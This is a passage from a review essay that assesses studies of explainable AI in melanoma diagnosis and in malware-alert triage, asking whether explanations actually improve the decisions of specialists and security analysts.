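Some of the largest tests of concept-style explanations with specialists concern melanoma. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) warn that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the classifier used it, even though the classifier may have responded to a surgical ink mark there.

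One dermatology system names the signs that dermatologists use and marks where they appear. Dermatologists were more confident in their own diagnoses with this system than with a classifier that gave no explanations, and they trusted it more. The system's explanations also matched those of dermatologists well. This suggests that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't show that the named signs determined the system's diagnosis. Greater confidence is useful only if the diagnoses are accurate enough to justify it.

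Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose the same 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles twice, first with a classifier's predictions and then with written and visual explanations of those predictions. Their average balanced accuracy, the mean of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

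The gain of 2.8 points is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists, which could matter in a disease where early detection saves lives. But the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, so some of the gain may have come from looking at each image again. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. The dermatologists looked at more separate points when they disagreed with the system or when the mole was difficult, which suggests that they were working harder. The eye tracking doesn't show whether the explanation changed their minds.

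Neither melanoma study compared concept explanations with heatmaps alone, although heatmaps are a common alternative. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review of 26 papers on skin cancer classifiers with explanations, found image-based explanations in 17 and text based on familiar concepts in 8. There is therefore better evidence that concept explanations can improve on a prediction alone than that they improve on a heatmap.

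### Why the results differ

Without explanations, people predicted the outputs of the husky and fox classifiers about equally well, yet CRAFT raised their accuracy by 33 points for huskies and lowered it by 8 for foxes, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the mixed results. A more likely reason is that the husky classifier followed a simple rule about the background, which a few pictures of snow or grass can convey, while the fox classifier's mistakes may have had no single cause. Concepts should help most when a classifier's behaviour can be described briefly in terms people already know.

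The five concepts in the experiment with imaginary animals produced the worst results of any study here, so keeping to Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit of 32 concepts isn't enough either. Those five concepts had no names and were only weakly related to the classifier's output.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may over-rely on written explanations because sentences sound assertive or human. This is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the wording from the content. The written explanations also gave details that a heatmap can't, such as the size and severity of a finding. A fair test would present the same facts in confident and hesitant language. Over-reliance also occurs without text, since most people in *HIVE* believed wrong answers that came with only a heatmap.

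The best-supported cause is error in the explanations, but the studies measured different kinds of error. In the experiment with curves, people became worse at predicting the classifier when heatmaps misrepresented it by pointing to the wrong place. On the x-rays, the explanations contained errors about the patient, which sometimes helped people by exposing bad advice. An explanation could describe the classifier accurately and still be wrong about the patient, or the reverse. None of the clinical studies measured whether the concepts or sentences reflected what the classifier had used, so they can't show whether more faithful explanations would have led to better diagnoses.

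## Which explanations can security analysts act on?

An explanation of a security alert is actionable if it helps a person choose or carry out one of several actions. An analyst first confirms or dismisses the alert. If the threat is real, someone has to contain it, for example by disconnecting a computer or blocking a network address. Someone may also write a detection rule, a pattern that finds other copies of the same malware. If the alert was false, an engineer may want to repair the classifier.

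### One file and four actions

Suppose a detector flags a Windows program that steals saved passwords and sends them to a control server. These are four explanations the analyst might receive, and the actions each one supports:

| Explanation | Confirm or dismiss | Contain | Write a rule | Repair the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A range of 512 bytes raised the score | Only after someone decodes the bytes | Only if they contain a clue such as an address | Yes, if the bytes are rare in other programs | Yes, if the range is padding or otherwise irrelevant |
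| One function raised the score | Yes, after someone reads its code | Yes, if the code shows which passwords it takes | Yes, from distinctive code | Yes, if the function is harmless library code |
| "Contacts a control server" raised the score | Partly, because someone must check the server | Suggests cutting off the network, but gives no address | Too general on its own | Yes, if the concept score is faithful |
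| A written report gives the behaviour, the address and the code responsible | Yes, if the evidence holds up | Yes, by blocking the address | Yes, from the address and the code | Only if the report draws on what the classifier used |

Repairing the classifier is the only one of these actions that always needs a faithful explanation. An analyst who blocks an address needs a true statement about the file, whether or not the address affected the score. Either kind of information can help an analyst dismiss an alert. For example, a packed installer is easier to clear if the analyst learns that the detector reacted only to the packing, or learns what the installer actually does.

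### What practitioners asked for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. The interviews covered four kinds of explanation: the features that most influenced the classifier, its confidence, similar files, and past events involving the same file. Between 14 and 16 participants expected each kind to help, but only three had seen a security tool highlight important features.

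Ten participants would use explanations to check whether the classifier was right, and nine would use them to understand the attack. Highlighted features suited both purposes, since an expert could see that a network had learned the wrong features or notice a pattern in the attack that people had missed. Confidence scores were useful for deciding which alerts to investigate by hand, but no participant thought they would help to understand an attack.

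Participants also wanted context to help them decide what to do next. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what. The manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block to stop an intruder from moving to other machines, and whether the attacker had chosen the company deliberately. Another participant suggested showing how experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. A classifier that receives only a file has no information about past incidents or the company's network, so even a perfect explanation of its computation couldn't provide this context.

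Participants also worried that a wrong explanation might persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack, and that a long one might only add work. One manager knew nobody who reacted to an alert without investigating it first, so an explanation that analysts can't check saves them little work. The manager who asked for addresses to block also considered such instructions riskier than general explanations, because a wrong instruction could make matters worse. Another manager thought such instructions might conflict with the team's playbooks, its approved procedures for each type of incident.

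Readable rules didn't solve the problem either. When a hand-written rule raised an alert, one manager's staff often had to find the rule's author to learn what it meant. Methods such as logic explained networks could cause the same difficulty, and their rules have no author to ask.

The interviews are good evidence about what practitioners want, but not about how much explanations would improve their work, because most participants were judging tools they had never used. Only two of the 18 were security analysts by job title, while seven were managers.

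### When features are already readable

To illustrate a highlighted feature, Mink and colleagues described a file classified as malicious because it sent requests to known control servers. They adapted their examples to each participant's work, but this one is much closer to a named concept than to a range of bytes. The favourable answers therefore don't show that practitioners would welcome byte-level attributions, and the complaints about missing context apply to readable features too.

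How much a concept adds depends on the classifier's input. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two kinds of malware detector. One kind uses features that experts designed, such as whether an Android app has permission to send text messages or starts when the phone does. Analysts can recognise the features that an attribution highlights, but it can only point to patterns that experts thought of in advance.

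Other detectors learn from raw program content. He and colleagues describe an Android detector that reads an app's opcodes, the codes for its individual instructions. For one malicious app with 28,245 opcodes, the explanation highlighted the ten most important types, which were scattered through the whole sequence and gave no hint of what the app did. A higher-level explanation is clearly more useful here, as it is with MalConv's header bytes.

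However, expert-designed features aren't always readable. The EMBER features, which many Windows detectors use, compress lists of text strings by hashing, so many different strings can share one number. An attribution for that number doesn't show which string mattered. It is therefore more useful to distinguish inputs that analysts recognise from those they don't than to distinguish attributions from concepts.

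### Readable attributions and better decisions

Even when the features are easy to read, an attribution may not improve decisions about alerts. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy tested this with 159 participants, most of them students, in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019). The alerts came from everyday data rather than security tools. Participants saw a classifier's positive prediction and judged whether it was correct, the same kind of task as confirming or dismissing an alert.

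In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each case twice, first with five facts about the person and the classifier's confidence, and then with SHAP values as well. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. Students may have tended to keep their first answer, though, which would hide some of the benefit.

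The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 57 participants judged predictions about pupils' mathematics grades from 13 facts, and each person saw a given case either with SHAP values or without them. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or reported mental effort. The timing data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so the experiment doesn't show whether SHAP affected speed.

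The SHAP values did change what people considered. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the values mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. Attributions can therefore draw people's attention to a fact without helping them decide whether the classifier is right.

This is weak evidence about security analysts, who know their field better and examine files with far more features. But the study compared the same task with and without an explanation, which most research on malware explanations doesn't do.

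### From instructions to functions

FINER turns attributions for opcodes or other small pieces of code into scores for the units an analyst would examine, usually functions. A function is a block of code that performs one task, such as reading stored passwords.

For gradient methods such as integrated gradients, FINER scores a function by adding up the sizes of the attributions inside it. For methods that alter the input, it replaces whole functions with code from harmless programs and records how the classifier's output changes. It then combines the scores from several methods, giving a method more weight if replacing its top-scoring functions lowers the malware probability more. For example, if replacing one method's top functions lowers the probability by 0.3 and replacing another's lowers it by 0.1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A function that scores 0.8 with the first method and 0.4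 with the second gets a combined score of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

FINER also retrains the classifier on altered malicious programs. It trains the classifier to label a program harmless when the highlighted parts have been replaced with harmless code, and malicious when only the other parts have been replaced. Retraining slightly improved a Windows detector's accuracy, from 88.8% to 90.4%. But the explanations describe the retrained classifier, so a company can't use them to find out why its old one raised an alert.

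He and colleagues tested the function scores on 13 files from three pieces of malware in which experts had identified the malicious functions. They measured how often a malicious function scored higher than a harmless one; random scores would give 0.5. FINER averaged about 0.90 across the files, compared with 0.68 for integrated gradients on the original classifier and 0.78 for DeepReflect, a tool that looks for unusual code. In one file with 81 functions, the two that contained the main password-stealing logic ranked first and second.

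This measured gain in locating malicious code could help an analyst confirm an alert or write a rule, but it doesn't show that the short list explains the classifier's decision. Replacing the 25 highest-scoring functions lowered the Windows detector's malware probability by only 0.21 on average, and lowering it by half required replacing about 350. The top functions may be the right ones to read, but the classifier could apparently use plenty of evidence elsewhere in the file.

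He et al. also consulted five experienced malware analysts, all of whom thought highlighted functions would be more useful than highlighted opcodes. The analysts then spent about 26 minutes per file analysing files with an average of 71 functions, and compared the explanations from FINER and DeepReflect. They chose FINER every time and rated it 4 out of 5 on average. For some files, analysts estimated that it could save more than 70% of the manual work.

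The 70% is the analysts' estimate, made after they had read the code, because nobody timed them with and without the explanation. All five also wanted to see how the functions were connected. A list can identify one function that reads passwords and another that sends data without showing whether the first passes anything to the second.

### From features to behaviours

Other methods translate a detector's features into descriptions of behaviour. In *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a detector called XMal. Its 158 features are permissions and API calls, which are requests an app makes to the operating system. XMal uses attention weights to pick out the six most important features present in an app. It then looks up a plain meaning for each and combines the meanings into a description using hand-written rules.

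For one malicious app, the top features included permission to start when the phone starts, access to the phone's identity number, and use of an internet connection. According to the resulting description, the app starts with the system, collects information about the device and sends it to a remote server. An analyst could confirm this by watching the app's network traffic, but the description doesn't include a server address to block.

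Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions with reports by malware experts. They split both texts into separate behaviours and calculated a score from the share of the experts' items that XMal found and the share of XMal's items that the experts had listed. In the example above, XMal found five of the experts' six items and added none of its own, for a score of 0.91 out of 1. The average over 170 apps was 0.80, but for one malware family it was only 0.33. Those apps did only one or two malicious things, but XMal still used six features.

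They also asked people, about 60% of them from industry, to rate 16 descriptions against the expert reports. The 30 valid responses averaged 3.7 out of 5, between "acceptable" and "good". Both evaluations measured whether the text described the app correctly, not whether it helped analysts work faster or more accurately.

The mistakes show how a plausible description can lead to the wrong action. XMal described one app as sending text messages to premium-rate numbers, a common way to steal money. The app was actually sending a download link to everyone in the user's contacts. An analyst who believed the description might check the phone bill when the urgent task was to warn the contacts. The detector had identified only the permission to send messages, and the claim about premium-rate numbers came from the hand-written rule.

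The descriptions were more helpful with false alarms. XMal misclassified two of 170 harmless apps, both built-in system apps on Huawei phones. The highlighted features showed that the apps connected to the internet and read information about the device, which system apps may do legitimately. An analyst who had that explanation and knew where the apps came from could dismiss the alerts, and an engineer could see that the detector needed to take an app's origin into account.

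An explanation can also name a behaviour with a short tag. *Deep Learning for Malware Captioning*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, trains a second model to predict 11 tags from a Windows malware detector's attributions. The tags include "ransomware" and "dropper", a program that installs other malware. When integrated gradients produced the attributions, the second model's most confident tag was correct 95% of the time, and the model predicted at least one correct tag 97% of the time.

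A correct tag can help an analyst choose a response. An analyst who sees "ransomware", for example, would isolate the computer quickly and check the backups. But the second model's accuracy measures how well the tags fit the malware and doesn't show why the detector flagged it. The figures also don't measure how often the model misses a second behaviour, which matters when a program both encrypts files and steals them.

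### Reports that cite the code

A written report can go further than a tag by giving the evidence for each claim. *TraceRAG* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for Android apps. It converts an app back into source code and splits the code into small pieces. A language model describes each piece, and the system stores the descriptions in a searchable database. The system then searches for suspicious behaviour, such as collecting personal data. A language model examines the retrieved code and can request related pieces. The final report contains the verdict, the suspicious behaviours and the chain of code that carries out each one.

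The verdicts matched the original labels for 90 of 100 apps, and for 96 after Zhang and colleagues corrected outdated and mistaken labels. They then sent reports on apps labelled as malware to specialists in Google's Android Security Team, who gave 31 responses covering 24 apps.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did the behaviours match your own analysis? | Yes 66%, no 21%, unsure 14% |
| Was the final verdict accurate? | Yes 53%, no 17%, unsure 30% |
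| Did the report identify the right malicious code? | Yes 56%, missed important code 16%, unsure 28% |

These answers are less favourable than the 96% accuracy suggests, although the specialists judged a different and smaller set of apps. In about a third of the responses, they rated all the highlighted code as helpful, and in another third they rated most of it as helpful but some as misleading. They complained of too much detail and of irrelevant code from standard software libraries. They rated the basic information about the app highest of all the parts of the report, at 4.83 out of 5, but software can extract that information without a language model. The detailed analysis scored 3.69.

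This is the best evidence here from working specialists, but it consists of opinions about finished reports. Several said the reports reduced manual inspection. Zhang and colleagues state that the system saves experts time, though they did not measure how long anyone took.

### Checking the claims before the analyst does

*Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce unsupported claims by dividing the analysis among several language-model agents. An Explorer examines a suspicious part of an Android app and proposes what it does. A Reviewer checks whether the code supports that claim and can send it back for more work. When the Explorer finds a definite behaviour, it looks up matching entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Security teams often organise their defences around this catalogue, so a correct entry can suggest what to do next.

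Qian and colleagues tested the technique labels on 20 apps, using the techniques already documented for each malware family as the reference. They compared the full system with versions that lacked one part and with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7. These are the averages over three runs:

| System | Correct labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Malaika | 75 | 37 |
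| Without the Reviewer | 78 | 40 |
| Without the ATT&CK lookup | 45 | 97 |
| Without program-analysis tools | 42 | 121 |
| Claude Code | 159 | 110 |

The Reviewer made little difference. Most of Malaika's precision came from the tools that trace how parts of the program connect and from looking up techniques instead of relying on the model's memory. Claude Code found more than twice as many correct techniques as Malaika but made about three times as many incorrect claims. Malaika's shorter list would suit an analyst who has to act on each claim, though someone searching for everything the malware could do might prefer Claude Code's.

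Some of the labels counted as incorrect were true. Qian and colleagues checked the claims against the code for one spyware app. One of Malaika's three "incorrect" labels described a real behaviour that was missing from the family's documentation. Another, that the app captured what users entered on screen, was based only on its permission to draw over other apps. An analyst who acted on that label could reset passwords unnecessarily.

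In a test of whole reports on 255 apps with reference reports by analysts, a language model acting as judge gave Malaika's reports a quality score of 56%, compared with 44% and 40% for two earlier systems. No analysts used the reports, so these results show closer agreement with the references but don't show whether Malaika helps analysts work better or faster.

### Does background knowledge improve a report?

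Malaika's lookup is a form of retrieval, in which a system finds outside text and adds it to a language model's prompt. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (Ng and Milani Fard, 2026) concludes that retrieval often makes malware explanations worse. In the study, three language models explained 1,702 reports from VirusTotal, a service that scans and runs suspicious files. Each prompt contained either the report alone or the report plus passages from 26 documents about malware and security.

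Ng and Milani Fard measured quality with BERTScore, using the text that GPT-5.1 wrote without retrieval as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.862 without retrieval and 0.858 with it. GPT OSS, a smaller model, scored 0.841 without retrieval and 0.818 or 0.849 with it, depending on the search method. GPT-5.1 scored 1 without retrieval, because its text was compared with itself, and 0.878 or 0.905 with retrieval.

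These scores don't support the conclusion, because they measure how much an explanation differs from GPT-5.1's, not whether it is worse. If retrieval helped GPT-5.1 correct a mistake or add a useful fact, the score would still fall. Nobody checked the explanations against the files or gave them to analysts.

The advice to use retrieval sparingly may still be sound. Ng and Milani Fard argue that a VirusTotal report often already contains enough evidence, and that general passages about malware distract the model. Malaika's results are compatible with this, because it searches only after finding a specific behaviour and only for the name of the matching technique. A general description of how trojans work doesn't tell an analyst what to block, so background text is worth including only if it is relevant to the file in question.

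### Ratings and time saved

None of the studies of function scores, behaviour descriptions, tags or written reports compared analysts' speed or accuracy with and without the explanation. They measured agreement with experts' labels or texts, or collected ratings. The x-ray study is a reason to be cautious about ratings, because its participants preferred written explanations but were more likely to accept wrong advice when given them.

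The time explanations save also depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose a file takes 26 minutes to analyse, as in He and colleagues' test. A correct report cuts this to 12 minutes, while a wrong one raises it to 50 because the analyst looks for behaviour that isn't there. If one report in six is wrong, the average is (5 × 12 + 50) / 6, or about 18 minutes, which saves about 8 minutes per file. If one in three is wrong, the average is about 25 minutes, which saves only about 1.

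The 12- and 50-minute figures are invented, but an error rate of one in six is realistic, since Google's specialists judged 17% of TraceRAG's verdicts wrong and were unsure about another 30%. The calculation also assumes that the analyst eventually notices every error. An analyst who believes a wrong report may finish in 12 minutes and miss the attack, which is the worst kind of failure, but a trial that measured only time would record it as a success.
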